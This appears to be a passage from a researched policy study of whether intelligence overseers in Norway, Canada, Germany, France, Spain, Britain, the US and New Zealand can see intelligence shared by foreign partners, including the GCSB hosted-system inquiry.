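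The foreign intelligence service is an exception. In 1999 parliament adopted a special procedure for disputes over access to its files, without amending the Act. In practice, the committee does not have free access to "particularly sensitive information". This includes the identities of human sources working for the Norwegian service or a partner, and certain operations abroad whose exposure could lead to deaths or seriously damage relations with another country. The service tells the committee how much material it has put in this category.

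Unlike the third-party rule, the Norwegian exception depends mainly on the harm that exposure could do. The committee can still see a partner's routine report, but not the name of one of Norway's own informants. The weakness is that the service itself labels the files that fall under the exception, and the committee can't easily check the label on a file it hasn't seen.

Canada has two overseers with different rights. A 2019 Act entitles the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, a body of appointed experts, to any information that a government department holds or controls, "despite any other Act of Parliament". The only exception is for cabinet confidences, which record ministers' private deliberations. The agency is therefore entitled to see a foreign partner's report in a department's files. Its members need security clearances, and the law binds them to secrecy for life.

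A separate committee of members of parliament, set up under a 2017 Act, has weaker rights. A minister can refuse it "special operational information" if disclosure would harm national security, and the legal definition of that term covers some information received from foreign entities. The experts may therefore be able to read a partner's report that the committee cannot.

Canada has remained in the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, since its review agency gained these rights. Norway and the Netherlands also remain close partners of larger services. This is fairly good evidence against the prediction that partners will stop sharing once an overseer can read their material. It doesn't prove that they share as much as before, because a partner can withhold a report without telling anyone, and nobody can observe what Canada would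 have received under a different law.

### What the German court required in 2020

Germany's Constitutional Court reached a similar position in a case brought by journalists and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders against the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad. On 19 May 2020 the court found several provisions of the BND law incompatible with the constitution's protection of private communications and the press. It also set out how independent bodies must oversee the service, and addressed the third-party rule in paragraphs 292 to 295.

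The court described the rule as an administrative practice that rests on agreements between services and is not legally binding. The government can therefore influence how much the rule matters in practice. Whether an overseer is a third party depends on how the state has designed the overseer and on what the services have agreed.

But the court held that the government and the BND remain bound by the assurances they have already given partners, who shared intelligence on the understanding that certain people would not see it. For the future, it required Germany to design its legal oversight bodies and change its agreements so that partners no longer consider those bodies third parties.

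The conditions for such a body are demanding:

- It must be independent of the service and the government, with its own budget and control over its own staff.
- It must be strictly committed to secrecy.
- It must stand outside parliament and parliament's political channels of communication.
- Its oversight must be comprehensive and must cover what the BND does with information from foreign services.
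- The arrangement must leave the BND able to continue working with those services.

The third condition explains why the court could order access in 2020 after refusing it in 2016. The earlier case concerned a parliamentary committee of inquiry, and the 2020 ruling leaves such committees with roughly the same access as before. The drawback is that elected politicians, who can change policy in response to a finding, may have to rely on experts who cannot tell them everything.

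The fourth and fifth conditions might conflict if partners stopped sharing. The judges pointed to other countries, where overseers have full access to the documents they need and cooperation continues. They gave the example of the tribunal that hears complaints against the British services. Relying on foreign experience was a considerable change from 2016, when the court had accepted the government's prediction of harm.

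New agreements widen the overseer's access only gradually, because old assurances remain binding. Suppose the BND receives the same amount of material from partners every year and keeps it for ten years. If partners who supply half of it accept new terms today, only 15% of the stored material will be open to the overseer after three years. Even after ten years, half will be closed. These figures are invented, but they show why the refusal of a few large partners could matter more than the wording of the German statute.

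### The Independent Control Council

In January 2021, the government responded to the ruling with a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). The resulting law created the Independent Control Council, which started work in January 2022. Its court-like panel decides in advance whether certain surveillance measures are lawful, and its administrative branch checks how the BND then collects and processes the data. The council is meant to make up for the fact that people abroad can hardly ever sue, because they rarely find out that the BND has spied on them.

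The council's remit was narrow at first. Wetzling (2024), in *Bedingt kontrollfähig*, pointed out that it covered only the BND's technical intelligence, meaning mass interception of foreign communications and hacking of foreigners' computers. It did not cover informants, undercover agents, the purchase of personal data from brokers, or the armed forces' own intelligence work. A partner's report based on an informant's account would probably have been outside the council's remit even if the partner had no objection. Even an overseer that does not count as a third party may therefore be unable to read a file if it concerns an activity the overseer has no power to review.

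Wetzling also found that the advance checks were too shallow and that the procedure for objecting to unlawful conduct was too slow and complicated. Some of the council's own members evidently wanted a stronger legal basis too. They published a draft law for discussion while the Chancellery was working on a different one, a step Wetzling called unique in the history of the Federal Republic.

Germany's federal data protection commissioner also had a statutory right to inspect BND files, but it turned out to be unenforceable. In late 2023 and early 2024, then-commissioner Ulrich Kelber asked to see the BND president's orders for hacking foreigners' computers. The BND refused, partly because it thought only the Independent Control Council could review them. Kelber filed an objection with the Chancellery, which supported the BND, and then sued. His successor, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, continued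 the case.

Germany's Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) dismissed the federal data protection commissioner's suit against the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) on 4 March 2026. In *Klage der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit gegen den Bundesnachrichtendienst* (2026), the judges held that the commissioner had no right that a court could enforce. The legislature had allowed the commissioner only to object to the Chancellery and ask for a response, and a right to sue would get round that limit. Neither the commissioner's independence nor the lack of a higher authority to settle disputes with the BND changed this. The judges noted that the legislature could have given the commissioner stronger powers, as it had for oversight of the federal criminal police.

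Although the court did not decide whether the commissioner or the council should review the orders, the case is relevant because an overseer that cannot enforce its right of access depends on the cooperation of the service it is checking. The case did not concern partners' material, but if the BND had refused a file because of a partner's objection, the commissioner could only have complained to the Chancellery. According to heise's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*, Specht-Riemenschneider feared that "control-free zones" would develop and called on lawmakers to create a way to bring such disputes to court. Norway avoids the problem by making the overseer's decisions binding, and Belgium by letting the overseer's chair settle some disputes.

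### The 2026 reform

Lawmakers chose to give most of the commissioner's work on the intelligence services to the Independent Control Council. The government's July 2026 draft ran to 707 pages, and outside organisations had ten days to comment. Görlitz (2026) assessed it in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation. Under the draft, the council would review the work of the BND and the domestic intelligence service. It would also take over the duties of the G 10 Commission, which had tried to obtain the NSA selector list in 2016.

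A single overseer with a wide remit has some advantages. The BND could no longer reject a request by arguing that another overseer was responsible, and foreign partners would have fewer people to worry about. Negotiating access for one specialised body should also be easier than for several. But Görlitz doubted that the council could do the work. The draft added only two members to its court-like panel, both required to be lawyers, and left the structure of the administrative branch unchanged. She argued that checking hacking tools and AI-based analysis requires computer specialists, whom the council lacks. Kelber (2026), in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent*, also criticised the reform for weakening independent oversight while greatly extending the services' powers.

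Lawyers disagreed about the scope of the council's new remit. Görlitz described it as covering the lawfulness of the services' work in general. Schantz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, read the draft as limiting the council to the processing of personal data, and cited the provision. On either reading, the council could examine a list like the NSA's selectors, because the list would contain personal data. On Schantz's reading, however, the council might be unable to examine a partner's report on a missile factory if the report named nobody.

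Görlitz noted that the draft would also let the domestic service read data from a phone or computer that it had received from a foreign intelligence service. Schantz thought the BND's power to pass unfiltered raw data to foreign services was constitutionally doubtful. He also rejected the argument that the BND needs some police powers because the third-party rule forbids it to inform the police of a foreign warning, so it has to act on the warning itself. Schantz replied that a promise to a partner should not change which German authority is responsible for public safety. In discussing the council, neither lawyer mentions a special rule on its access to partners' intelligence. Such a rule would show whether Germany had moved from negotiating access partner by partner to a general right like Canada's.

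*Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) reports that Nina Warken, the minister in charge of the Chancellery, told the Bundestag that transferring oversight to the council would strengthen it. Clara Bünger of Die Linke thought the bill would make oversight worse. Just before the final vote, the governing parties made further changes, including a power for the domestic service to target organised crime (Leisegang and Biselli, 2026, *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*), so the lawyers' criticisms of the July draft may not all apply to the final text.

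The Bundestag passed the amended bill on 13 November 2026 by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to the official record of the vote, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). The bill then had to go through the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, and the federal president had to sign it before it could be published and take effect.

### When a partner names the overseer as a third party

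Treating an overseer as part of the receiving state, rather than a third party, works best when an agreement does not mention overseers. The services can then interpret "third party" according to the receiving state's law. If a partner specifies that the oversight body is a third party and may not see the partner's reports, the services can no longer rely on that interpretation, and the receiving state has to decide whether its own law or the partner's condition takes priority.

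| Overseer | Likely result if the overseer asks for the report |
|---|---|
| Belgian committee, Dutch committee | The service must show it, because the statute has no exception for partners' material |
| Swedish oversight bodies | The service should normally show it, and the secrecy rule continues to apply |
| Norwegian committee | The committee decides after considering the partner's interest, unless the report is particularly sensitive |
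| Canadian review agency | The department must show it |
| Canadian committee of parliamentarians | A minister may refuse if the report is special operational information and disclosure would harm national security |
| German Independent Control Council | An existing assurance remains binding, and the government must seek different terms for the future |

Where overseers have a firm statutory right to see partners' intelligence, the service should not agree to withhold it from them. A Dutch officer who promises to keep a report from CTIVD is promising to break Dutch law. The honest course is to explain the law and let the partner decide whether to share. Some partners will refuse, but others may remove a source's name or agree that the overseer will read the report only on the service's premises. These measures address most of the risk without giving the partner a veto.

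The German position is harder to work out. The 2020 ruling requires oversight to cover partners' information and the BND to remain able to cooperate, but it does not specify which requirement takes priority if an important partner refuses every new agreement. The government could decline the partner's reports, which would protect oversight but might lead to deaths. It could also accept them on the old terms indefinitely, but then the overseer's access would depend on the partner's consent, as it did in 2016. An indefinite exception is hard to reconcile with the ruling, because the judges said that the government "must" ensure that overseers are no longer third parties.

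An emergency is the best argument for a temporary exception. If a partner offers to warn the BND about a bombing planned for tomorrow, but only if the overseer doesn't see the warning, few people would want the BND to refuse. The BND could accept the warning, tell the overseer that it holds a restricted report, and ask the partner to lift the restriction once the danger has passed. The overseer would then know that a report was being withheld and could count how often the BND made such exceptions. If the number kept rising, the overseer could ask whether the partner was using emergencies to avoid oversight.

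The partner's bargaining power also depends on what other states do. A large service can punish one small state for insisting on access by sharing intelligence with that state's neighbours instead. If ten states have the same rule, the large service would lose much more of the intelligence it receives in return by cutting them all off.

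## States that keep some overseers away from partners' intelligence

Most parliamentary committees in the European Union cannot read the intelligence that foreign services send, according to *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a 2017 study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Germany's parliamentary oversight panel acknowledged that it lacked this access and called for a change in the law. Where a statute does not mention international cooperation, some states infer that overseers may see this intelligence, while others infer from the silence and the third-party rule that they may not.

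The study cites French, Spanish and British laws as explicit examples of exclusion. All three are still in force. France excludes partners' material outright, Spain excludes it under the terms of its agreements with partners, and Britain leaves the decision to a minister. The overall count may be out of date because FRA (2023) only partly updated the earlier findings.

### France and Spain

France's parliamentary delegation on intelligence, created in 2007, has four deputies and four senators. It receives the national intelligence strategy and annual reports on the services' spending and activity. It can also ask the prime minister for other documents it needs, but not for those about current operations, operational methods, or exchanges with foreign services and international intelligence bodies. The French Sénat's *L'essentiel sur… la DPR et la CVFS* (2026) reprints the law, in the version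 in force since July 2021.

This ban is wider than the third-party rule. It covers "exchanges", which include what France sends as well as what it receives, and the law makes no exception when the partner consents. If Germany's BND told the French government it did not object to the delegation reading a German report, the delegation would still have no right to it.

France also limits what its expert overseer, the CNCTR, can see. It reviews requests for surveillance before the prime minister decides on them. The 2015 law that created the commission lets it ask the prime minister for whatever it needs, except material from foreign services and anything that could identify a source. The commission is only partly an expert body, since four of its nine members are sitting members of parliament and four come from France's two highest courts (CNCTR, 2025).

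In Spain, a committee of the Congress of Deputies oversees the National Intelligence Centre. *Ley 11/2002, de 6 de mayo, reguladora del Centro Nacional de Inteligencia* (BOE, the official gazette, 2002) gives the committee access to classified matters, except those concerning the centre's sources and methods. It also excludes material from foreign services or international organisations, "en los términos establecidos" (on the terms set) in the agreements for exchanging classified information. Members must return the documents after reading them and may not keep copies.

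The reference to agreements probably gives Spain more room than France has to let its committee read partners' reports. If a partner agreed in writing that the committee could read them, the exception would arguably not apply. But the partner can also insist that the committee be kept out, and outsiders usually cannot read the agreement to find out which it chose.

The text of the Spanish law last changed in June 2021, after a Constitutional Court ruling annulled part of an unrelated article, and the exception remains in place. Sánchez Castrillo (2026) reported in *El bloqueo parlamentario deja herida de muerte la reforma de la ley* that a separate reform of the late-1960s official secrets law had stalled in parliament by August 2026. Under that law, classified papers stay secret until the government decides to release them, so historians may never be able to check the partner material that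 the committee could not see.

### A minister decides in Britain

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* classes information from a foreign government as "sensitive" if that government does not consent to its disclosure. According to the Act's official notes, the previous law, from 1994, had the same category.

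The FRA study cites this definition as an exclusion, but a partner's refusal alone does not keep information from the committee. A Secretary of State (a senior minister) must also decide that the committee should not see it "in the interests of national security". The head of an intelligence agency cannot make that decision.

Suppose the committee asks GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, for an assessment written by the American NSA. If the NSA consents, the minister cannot use the foreign-consent category, though the assessment might still be sensitive because it describes a source or an operation. If the NSA objects, the minister must judge whether showing it to nine people under a legal duty of secrecy would harm national security. A minister who expects the NSA to share less in future can conclude that it would, and the Act gives the committee no appeal. The NSA therefore has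 no formal veto, but its threats can strongly influence the minister's decision.

The minister can also refuse to disclose information that they would think it proper to withhold from an ordinary parliamentary committee. The reasons can go beyond national security and might include diplomatic embarrassment.

The committee's remit also limits what it can demand. It can examine a particular operation if both it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest, or if the prime minister asks it to. Otherwise it must rely on what the agencies volunteer. The committee might therefore be unable to get a partner's report about a current operation, even if the partner did not object.

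### The committee's inquiry into foreign partnerships

For *International Partnerships* (2023), the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament examined how the UK intelligence agencies choose and manage partners, handle legal risks, and work with the Five Eyes and European services. The committee took evidence from the heads of the three main agencies, the chief of defence intelligence and the foreign secretary, and received a large amount of written evidence. It was satisfied overall with the evidence on how the agencies manage these relationships.

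In October 2020 the agency heads asked the committee to reduce the scope of the inquiry significantly. The committee considered this an unacceptable attempt to frustrate its scrutiny, "by one Agency in particular". It repeated its request for evidence on 3 November and received the full written evidence on 23 November. In its account of the delay, the committee blames the agencies and does not mention a partner withholding consent.

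The committee could not publish everything it saw. It removed details of partnerships that the British services or their partners had not publicly acknowledged, and it did not publish the profile it wrote of one country or the case study it wrote of another. By law, the prime minister can require the committee to exclude material that would harm the agencies' work. The committee marks each cut with asterisks, so readers know where something is missing.

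The inquiry is good evidence that a parliamentary body can examine foreign partnerships in some depth, but weaker evidence that it can see partners' own intelligence, because the committee could learn how MI6 decides whether to trust a foreign service without reading the reports that service sends.

### The British tribunal and commissioner

Two other British bodies have stronger rights of access. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, made up of judges and senior lawyers, hears complaints about surveillance and the conduct of the intelligence services. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads other judges who approve warrants and inspectors who check how the services use their powers. The law obliges the services to give both bodies the documents they require, with no exception for information that a foreign government does not want disclosed.

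| | Intelligence and Security Committee | Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Members of both Houses of Parliament | Judges and senior lawyers | Senior judges, supported by inspectors |
| Main work | Policy, spending, administration and some past operations | Complaints | Warrants and inspections |
| Partner's intelligence | A minister may withhold it if the partner objects and national security requires it | The services must disclose what the tribunal requires | The services must disclose what the commissioner requires |
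| Publication | The prime minister may require cuts | The tribunal may not reveal material that would harm national security | The prime minister may cut the published annual report |

The tribunal used its access after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed in 2013 how much the NSA was collecting. Campaign groups complained that British services were receiving the NSA's intercepts without adequate legal safeguards. The tribunal examined the services' internal rules in closed hearings, which led the government to publish a description of some of the rules, though not the NSA's material. In February 2015 the tribunal ruled that the arrangements had been unlawful until that disclosure, because the public had not known what the safeguards were.

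The commissioner's work is more routine and includes checking whether the services follow British rules on sending and receiving intelligence about people detained by foreign states. An inspector can look at individual cases, whereas the parliamentary committee mostly examines policy.

### The United States

US law requires the president to keep the Senate and House intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities. Agency heads must supply the information the committees request, but with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. The law gives no authority to withhold information merely because it is classified. It does not specifically exclude intelligence from foreign partners, but the "due regard" clause gives the executive room to argue for withholding it.

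Agreements with partners can strengthen that argument. In *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships*, a Congressional Research Service report, DeVine (2019) explains that the third-party rule in many of these agreements covers even oversight organisations. DeVine found that foreign agencies with ties to American intelligence had "often escaped the reach of congressional oversight".

Congress has still learned a good deal about the dangers of relying on partners, but only after failures had happened. It criticised the agencies for being unable to independently check foreign sources such as "Curveball", the German service's informant who invented reports about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. It also intervened when cuts to American collection in the 1970s and 1990s left the agencies too dependent on foreign services.

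The Senate committee's investigation of CIA detention, published in part in 2014, shows how much overseers' access depends on the executive. The committee reviewed millions of pages of CIA records, but the White House withheld about 9,400 documents while it considered whether to invoke executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential. The CIA also asked that the classified version given to committee members not name the countries that had hosted its secret prisons, so the report identified each country by a letter.

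Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, usually have more direct access. The CIA's inspector general has a statutory right to the agency's records, with no general exception for a partner's material. The CIA director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. This requirement is a useful safeguard because the committees are outside the agency.

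### Why parliaments see less than experts

Expert bodies generally get more access than parliaments, but the difference is less clear than the British case suggests. *Surveillance by intelligence services* reports that every EU country with detailed laws on mass surveillance gave at least one overseer full access to all relevant information. France was one of these countries, yet its expert commission cannot demand material from foreign services. "Full access" in such comparisons may therefore cover only a country's own surveillance. FRA also found that states often treat oversight bodies in general, not just parliaments, as third parties.

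Governments worry that politicians will leak, with some basis. In December 2016 WikiLeaks published more than 2,000 documents from the German parliament's NSA inquiry, and police suspected a source inside parliament. But the largest known leak about the NSA came from Snowden, who had access through his job in the executive branch's own system. Without figures on how often each group leaks, these cases don't show that politicians are more likely to leak than officials. The risk of sharing a report also depends on how many people already have access. Nine committee members add little risk if hundreds of analysts can already open it, but they may add a lot if only five people have seen it.

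Lack of security clearance is a weaker reason to keep overseers away from partners' intelligence, because states can fix it. French law already authorises members of the parliamentary intelligence delegation to see classified information, requires clearance for their staff and makes their work a defence secret, but it still excludes exchanges with foreign services from what they can see. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act binds members of the Intelligence and Security Committee, but a minister can still refuse them information.

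Party politics clearly affects some parliamentary overseers, though not always in the way governments fear. The British committee did not exist for eight months after the 2019 election. When it met in July 2020, the government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, as chair. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won with opposition votes, and the party suspended him from its parliamentary group. This is good evidence that the government tried to influence the committee, but not that the members used secrets for party advantage.

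The bodies' purposes better explain the difference. A tribunal or inspector mainly checks whether the services obeyed the law, and can often do so in private. Members of parliament also ask whether a partnership is wise and who should answer for its failures. They usually need to persuade the public, which can worry a partner even if nobody leaks. The German Constitutional Court's 2020 ruling reflected this distinction by requiring the BND's expert overseer to be separate from parliament.

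The French parliament's exclusion from partners' files is partly left over from its earlier exclusion from nearly all intelligence files. According to the Sénat, the conflict between public parliamentary debate and defence secrecy long seemed an impassable barrier in France. Between 1971 and 1999, French lawmakers proposed an intelligence oversight body 14 times without success.

### What the European Court of Human Rights decided

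Campaign groups and journalists brought *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* to the European Court of Human Rights after Snowden's disclosures. The main submission on the third-party rule came from the French government, which had intervened in the case. France argued that a state decides whether to share intelligence largely by judging how reliable the receiving service is, so the receiving state has to guarantee strict confidentiality and its safeguards have to be compatible with the third-party rule. France warned that states might refuse to share without that assurance.

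The submission concerned how services handle shared material. It did not directly argue that overseers are third parties, although a government could use the same reasoning to exclude them. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression argued that intelligence from abroad should meet the same standards as a state's own surveillance, since otherwise governments could outsource spying to their partners.

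In May 2021, the court's Grand Chamber found that Britain's own system of mass interception had violated the right to privacy, but by twelve votes to five it found no violation in how Britain received intelligence from foreign services. The judges held that a state must have a clear legal basis for requesting intercepted material, must not use a partner to get round its own law, and must protect the material properly once it arrives. They also required independent supervision and the possibility of independent review afterwards, and counted the British tribunal and the commissioner then responsible among the safeguards.

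The court had raised a similar concern in *Al Nashiri v. Poland*, a case about a prisoner whom the CIA had held secretly in Poland. It doubted whether Poland had adequate safeguards against rights violations by its intelligence services, even though Polish law did not expressly limit oversight of international cooperation.

Neither judgment settles whether an overseer counts as a third party, and the 2021 judgment does not require states to give parliaments access to partners' intelligence. Britain could rely on its tribunal and commissioner, but a state that also keeps partners' material from its expert body has a harder case to make. The CNCTR's *Rapport annuel* on its work in 2023 argued that European case law required France to change its law, particularly on exchanges with foreign services.

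## What access alone does not give an overseer

A statute can give an overseer access to files without removing other limits on its work. If France gave the CNCTR the right to read partners' intelligence, for example, the commission could still ask only for files it knew about. Secrecy laws might stop it from publishing what it found, and it normally couldn't compare its findings with those of an overseer in the partner's country.

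### A foreign system in a New Zealand building

From 2013 to 2020, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), hosted a surveillance system for a foreign partner without telling the responsible minister. The country's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Brendan Horsley, has investigative powers similar to those of a royal commission, but his office learned of the system only in late 2020, after it had broken down. In March 2024 he published an unclassified account, *Inquiry into GCSB's hosting of a foreign capability* (Horsley, 2024).

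The partner supplied and controlled the hardware, which was in a GCSB facility. GCSB intercepted signals under its own legal authority, and the hardware selected some and sent them to the partner. The partner combined them with other information to produce intelligence that could help find "remote targets". Horsley found that this intelligence could support military action when used with other sources.

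Horsley names neither the partner nor the system. The journalist Nicky Hager believes the system was APPARITION, which the American NSA described in a 2008 report as a way of precisely locating small satellite terminals, used to reach the internet in places far from the main networks. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, also reported evidence that the system was American and used for operations to capture or kill people (*GCSB foreign spying capability under scrutiny*, 2024). Horsley's report confirms neither account.

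### Who approved the system

The idea that GCSB could host the system dates from 2009. Sir Bruce Ferguson, then director-general, reportedly had "no problem" with it, and other senior officials thought it an "operational call". Staff prepared a presentation on the legal and moral questions for a meeting for which there are no minutes. They also consulted the agency that ran the system and another that already hosted it. In late 2010 a senior GCSB officer signed an agreement in principle.

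Staff spent much of 2011 working on a memorandum of understanding. They argued about the system's military uses, and the concerns reached the top of the agency. GCSB did not take up an offer to remove the system's capacity for military targeting, and Horsley could not tell whether anyone had seriously considered the offer. Late that year the acting director-general, Simon Murdoch, wrote in an email that the agency's lawyers should be closely involved, that the minister might need to know or consent, and that GCSB might need to consult the Inspector-General.

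Murdoch left the week before Christmas. Ian Fletcher took over in February 2012, and a deputy director signed the memorandum in March. Fletcher told the inquiry that he did not recall a briefing on the system. Horsley found no record that anyone had told the minister or the Inspector-General about it, or had done the further legal analysis that Murdoch expected.

Even so, hosting the system was lawful. An authorisation from 2008 let GCSB share intelligence with a long list of agencies, including this partner, and set no conditions on how. The minister had received the document to sign with no supporting information. Horsley called this "manifestly inadequate" but concluded that the authorisation was broad enough to cover the system. He still found that GCSB had acted improperly, because a decision this important should have gone to the minister. An overseer who checked only whether GCSB had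 permission to share intelligence would have found a valid authorisation and no sign of the system.

### Why the records were poor

On paper, GCSB had a great deal of control. Under the memorandum, the system was to operate with the New Zealand government's "full knowledge and concurrence", and GCSB was to have access to the results and a consolidated list of current and planned collection. But the partner did not need GCSB's active approval for each task. It was to notify GCSB by email, and GCSB would reply only if it objected.

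In practice, GCSB staff had little idea what they were supposed to check. The agency wrote no policy for handling the partner's requests, and apparently only the partner gave any training. Some staff had to ask the partner for a copy of the memorandum that their own agency had signed. One staff member wrote that the data flow "should be totally invisible to us". The other agency that hosted the system had written procedures for who reviewed, approved and carried out each task, so these failures were avoidable.

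Horsley had to reconstruct the system's use from scattered sources. Using the partner's records, GCSB had counted eight tasks over two years, seven of which it had requested itself. The partner could not supply older records because of what GCSB called a "system upgrade". Horsley found another 29 emailed requests to change which signals the system received, and 22 tasks in monthly reports from 2013 and 2014. Allowing for overlap between some of these sources, he identified at least 45 apparent uses of the system.

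The true number is probably higher. In emails, staff mentioned large volumes of data leaving the system at times when Horsley could find no request, and they seem to have noticed only because the data flow caused technical problems. Checking a random sample of the recorded tasks would not have revealed this, since a task with no record could not be in the sample.

Only one record gave a task's purpose. This undermined another safeguard, a human rights policy that the minister's authorisation required GCSB to follow from 2017. The policy let GCSB share information with this partner unless it had a specific indication that doing so would contribute to a human rights breach. GCSB could hardly have noticed such an indication without knowing why the partner wanted the data.

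For the same reason, Horsley could not determine whether the system in New Zealand had supported military action. He thought its data was less likely to have done so than data from other places, because GCSB collects signals from a limited area. It would have been unlawful for GCSB to collect new signals at the partner's request to support a military operation, and Horsley had "no comfort" that this had never happened.

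### How GCSB found the system again

Senior staff and the legal team lost sight of the system soon after it was installed. GCSB rediscovered it in 2020, after concerns about another partner system there led to what Horsley's summary describes as an internal audit. An equipment failure stopped the system the same year. GCSB told the Inspector-General, ordered that the system stay off, and later returned the hardware to the partner. It said in GCSB (2024) that it had reported the matter itself and was "a very different organisation today".

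GCSB deserves some credit for reporting the system, but the Inspector-General's powers played no part in finding it. Horsley (2024) explains in *Annual Report 2023-2024* that his office reviews every intelligence warrant. None of the relevant warrant applications mentioned the system, because the people who wrote them did not know about it. Horsley accepted that GCSB had met its duty of candour, since the warrants concerned collecting signals, not sharing them later.

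There is no evidence that GCSB deliberately hid the system from the Inspector-General after 2013. If he had asked the agency's leaders for a list of foreign systems, they would probably have given him an honest answer that left it out. Only a search of the equipment or the old agreements, or a conversation with the right engineer, would have revealed it. The Inspector-General's office was also less able to search when GCSB signed the memorandum, because it did not take its present form, with its own investigators, until 2014–15.

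### What stayed secret, and for whom

The IGIS gave a more detailed classified report to GCSB and the minister, Judith Collins. It explains how the partner and GCSB coordinated the system, gave it tasks and stored the results, and what the main uses were. The public version gives dates, decisions and failures, but few facts about the system itself. Horsley, like METR in its assessment of Anthropic, could tell readers that he had left out important details but not what they were.

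Some of this secrecy protected the partner, though outsiders cannot tell how much. When asked for more under New Zealand's freedom of information law, GCSB's director-general, Andrew Clark, gave two possible grounds for refusing. Disclosure could harm New Zealand's security or defence, or affect how other governments entrust information to New Zealand. RNZ does not report which ground applied to which facts, or whether GCSB had asked the partner to consent to the release of any of them.

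Clark confirmed that GCSB had not hosted an earlier version of the system, but he would not discuss how anyone had used it. He also refused to answer questions about the other partner system, which had caused concern in 2020, saying only that every system that needed authorisation had it. This is not very reassuring, because the forgotten system had been lawfully authorised too.

The limits on publication go beyond this inquiry. Horsley summarised three of his reviews of GCSB in his 2024–25 annual report, including one of how it shares raw data with partners. In its notice of the annual report, the IGIS said that there would be no further public report on these reviews. Too much of the material was classified for him to publish more. The Inspector-General can still tell the minister what is wrong and press the agency to fix it. But if the minister and the agency are content to leave a problem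 alone, the public may not learn enough to object.

### What GCSB did about the recommendations

GCSB accepted all five of Horsley's recommendations, which are not binding. RNZ's *GCSB completes audit of systems, including capabilities of foreign partners* (2024) covers the completed audit, and Horsley's *Work Programme 2026-27* (2026) has the latest information on agreements.

| Recommendation | Follow-up |
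|---|---|
| Audit all GCSB systems, including those of foreign partners | Complete by September 2024 |
| Compile a register of collection or analysis systems that foreign partners operate in New Zealand | Work under way in 2024; the 2026 work programme does not mention it |
| Review and monitor international agreements within set periods | Work under way in 2024 |
| Let the Inspector-General see new international agreements when GCSB enters into them | By June 2026, his office reviewed or was consulted on cooperation agreements with foreign partners |
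| Write guidance on consulting the minister about significant agreements | Work under way in 2024 |

A legal right to records is of limited use while an overseer waits for a way to open them. Horsley was satisfied with progress in September 2024, but other parts of his work with GCSB were moving slowly. In his annual report the next month, he wrote that late replies had delayed the last phase of the inquiry by some months and that some problems with his office's access to GCSB records were "progressing very slowly".

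In 2021, before Horsley finished the inquiry, GCSB and New Zealand's security service adopted a policy requiring a central register of agreements with foreign agencies. Horsley thought that if the 2012 memorandum had been on such a register, it might have received more attention inside GCSB and been visible to his office. The register he recommended in 2024 covers the systems themselves. That distinction would also matter for a register of AI partnerships, because staff can sign an agreement and then forget the system, or install a system under an agreement that barely describes it.

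A register depends on what staff enter in it, so the audit was probably the more important recommendation. An auditor can walk through a building and find a computer that nobody has listed. Access to agreements would not have been enough either. The memorandum provided for full knowledge and a regular review, which would probably have reassured the Inspector-General if he had read it in 2012, but GCSB never carried out the review.

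In 2012, Born and Leigh recommended that overseers receive every intelligence-sharing agreement when services sign or revise it, and carry out random audits where possible to check compliance. *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, a chapter of the EU rights agency's 2017 study, quotes their advice and notes that very few EU countries' laws provided for outside review of such agreements. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands were among the exceptions.

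In June 2026 Horsley planned to review how GCSB decides on partners' requests for information from a particular source. He intended to find out whether he could usefully check a sample of requests, including the conditions attached to them and the partners' assurances. GCSB had made hardly any such checks on the system it hosted.

### Five overseers and half an exchange each

Horsley could not examine the partner's computers or discuss the system with the partner, so he saw only part of a larger programme, about which GCSB itself knew little. Any overseer of an international exchange has a similar problem, because its powers end at the border.

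In 2015, overseers from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland began a joint project to find out how much they could do about this. Each investigated how its own country's services exchanged data about foreign terrorist fighters, people who had travelled abroad to join groups such as ISIS. They described the results in a statement, *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (EOS Committee and others, 2018).

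The five overseers investigated at roughly the same time, each under its national law. Between them, they could examine a service's reasons for trusting a partner, its agreements with that partner, and whether a particular exchange was lawful. They could also check the quality of the data, including whether a message stated how reliable it was and how the recipient could use it. They met regularly to compare methods, interpret their laws, and discuss their findings and conclusions.

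The five overseers did not exchange classified information. None had an explicit legal basis for giving data to a foreign overseer, so they could not match a message that one service had sent with the file where another had stored it. On several occasions they could not even discuss things all five already knew, such as the contents of agreements between their services. Information that was public in one country could be confidential in another.

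Suppose a Norwegian service sends a Danish service the name of a man who may have travelled to Syria. The Norwegian overseer judges the transfer proportionate, partly because it assumes the Danes will delete the name within a year if they find nothing. The Danish service keeps it for ten years. Danish law allows this in this invented case, so the Danish overseer finds nothing wrong, and the Norwegian overseer never learns that its assumption was false. Each overseer has full access to its own service's files, but neither can see the problem without talking to the other.

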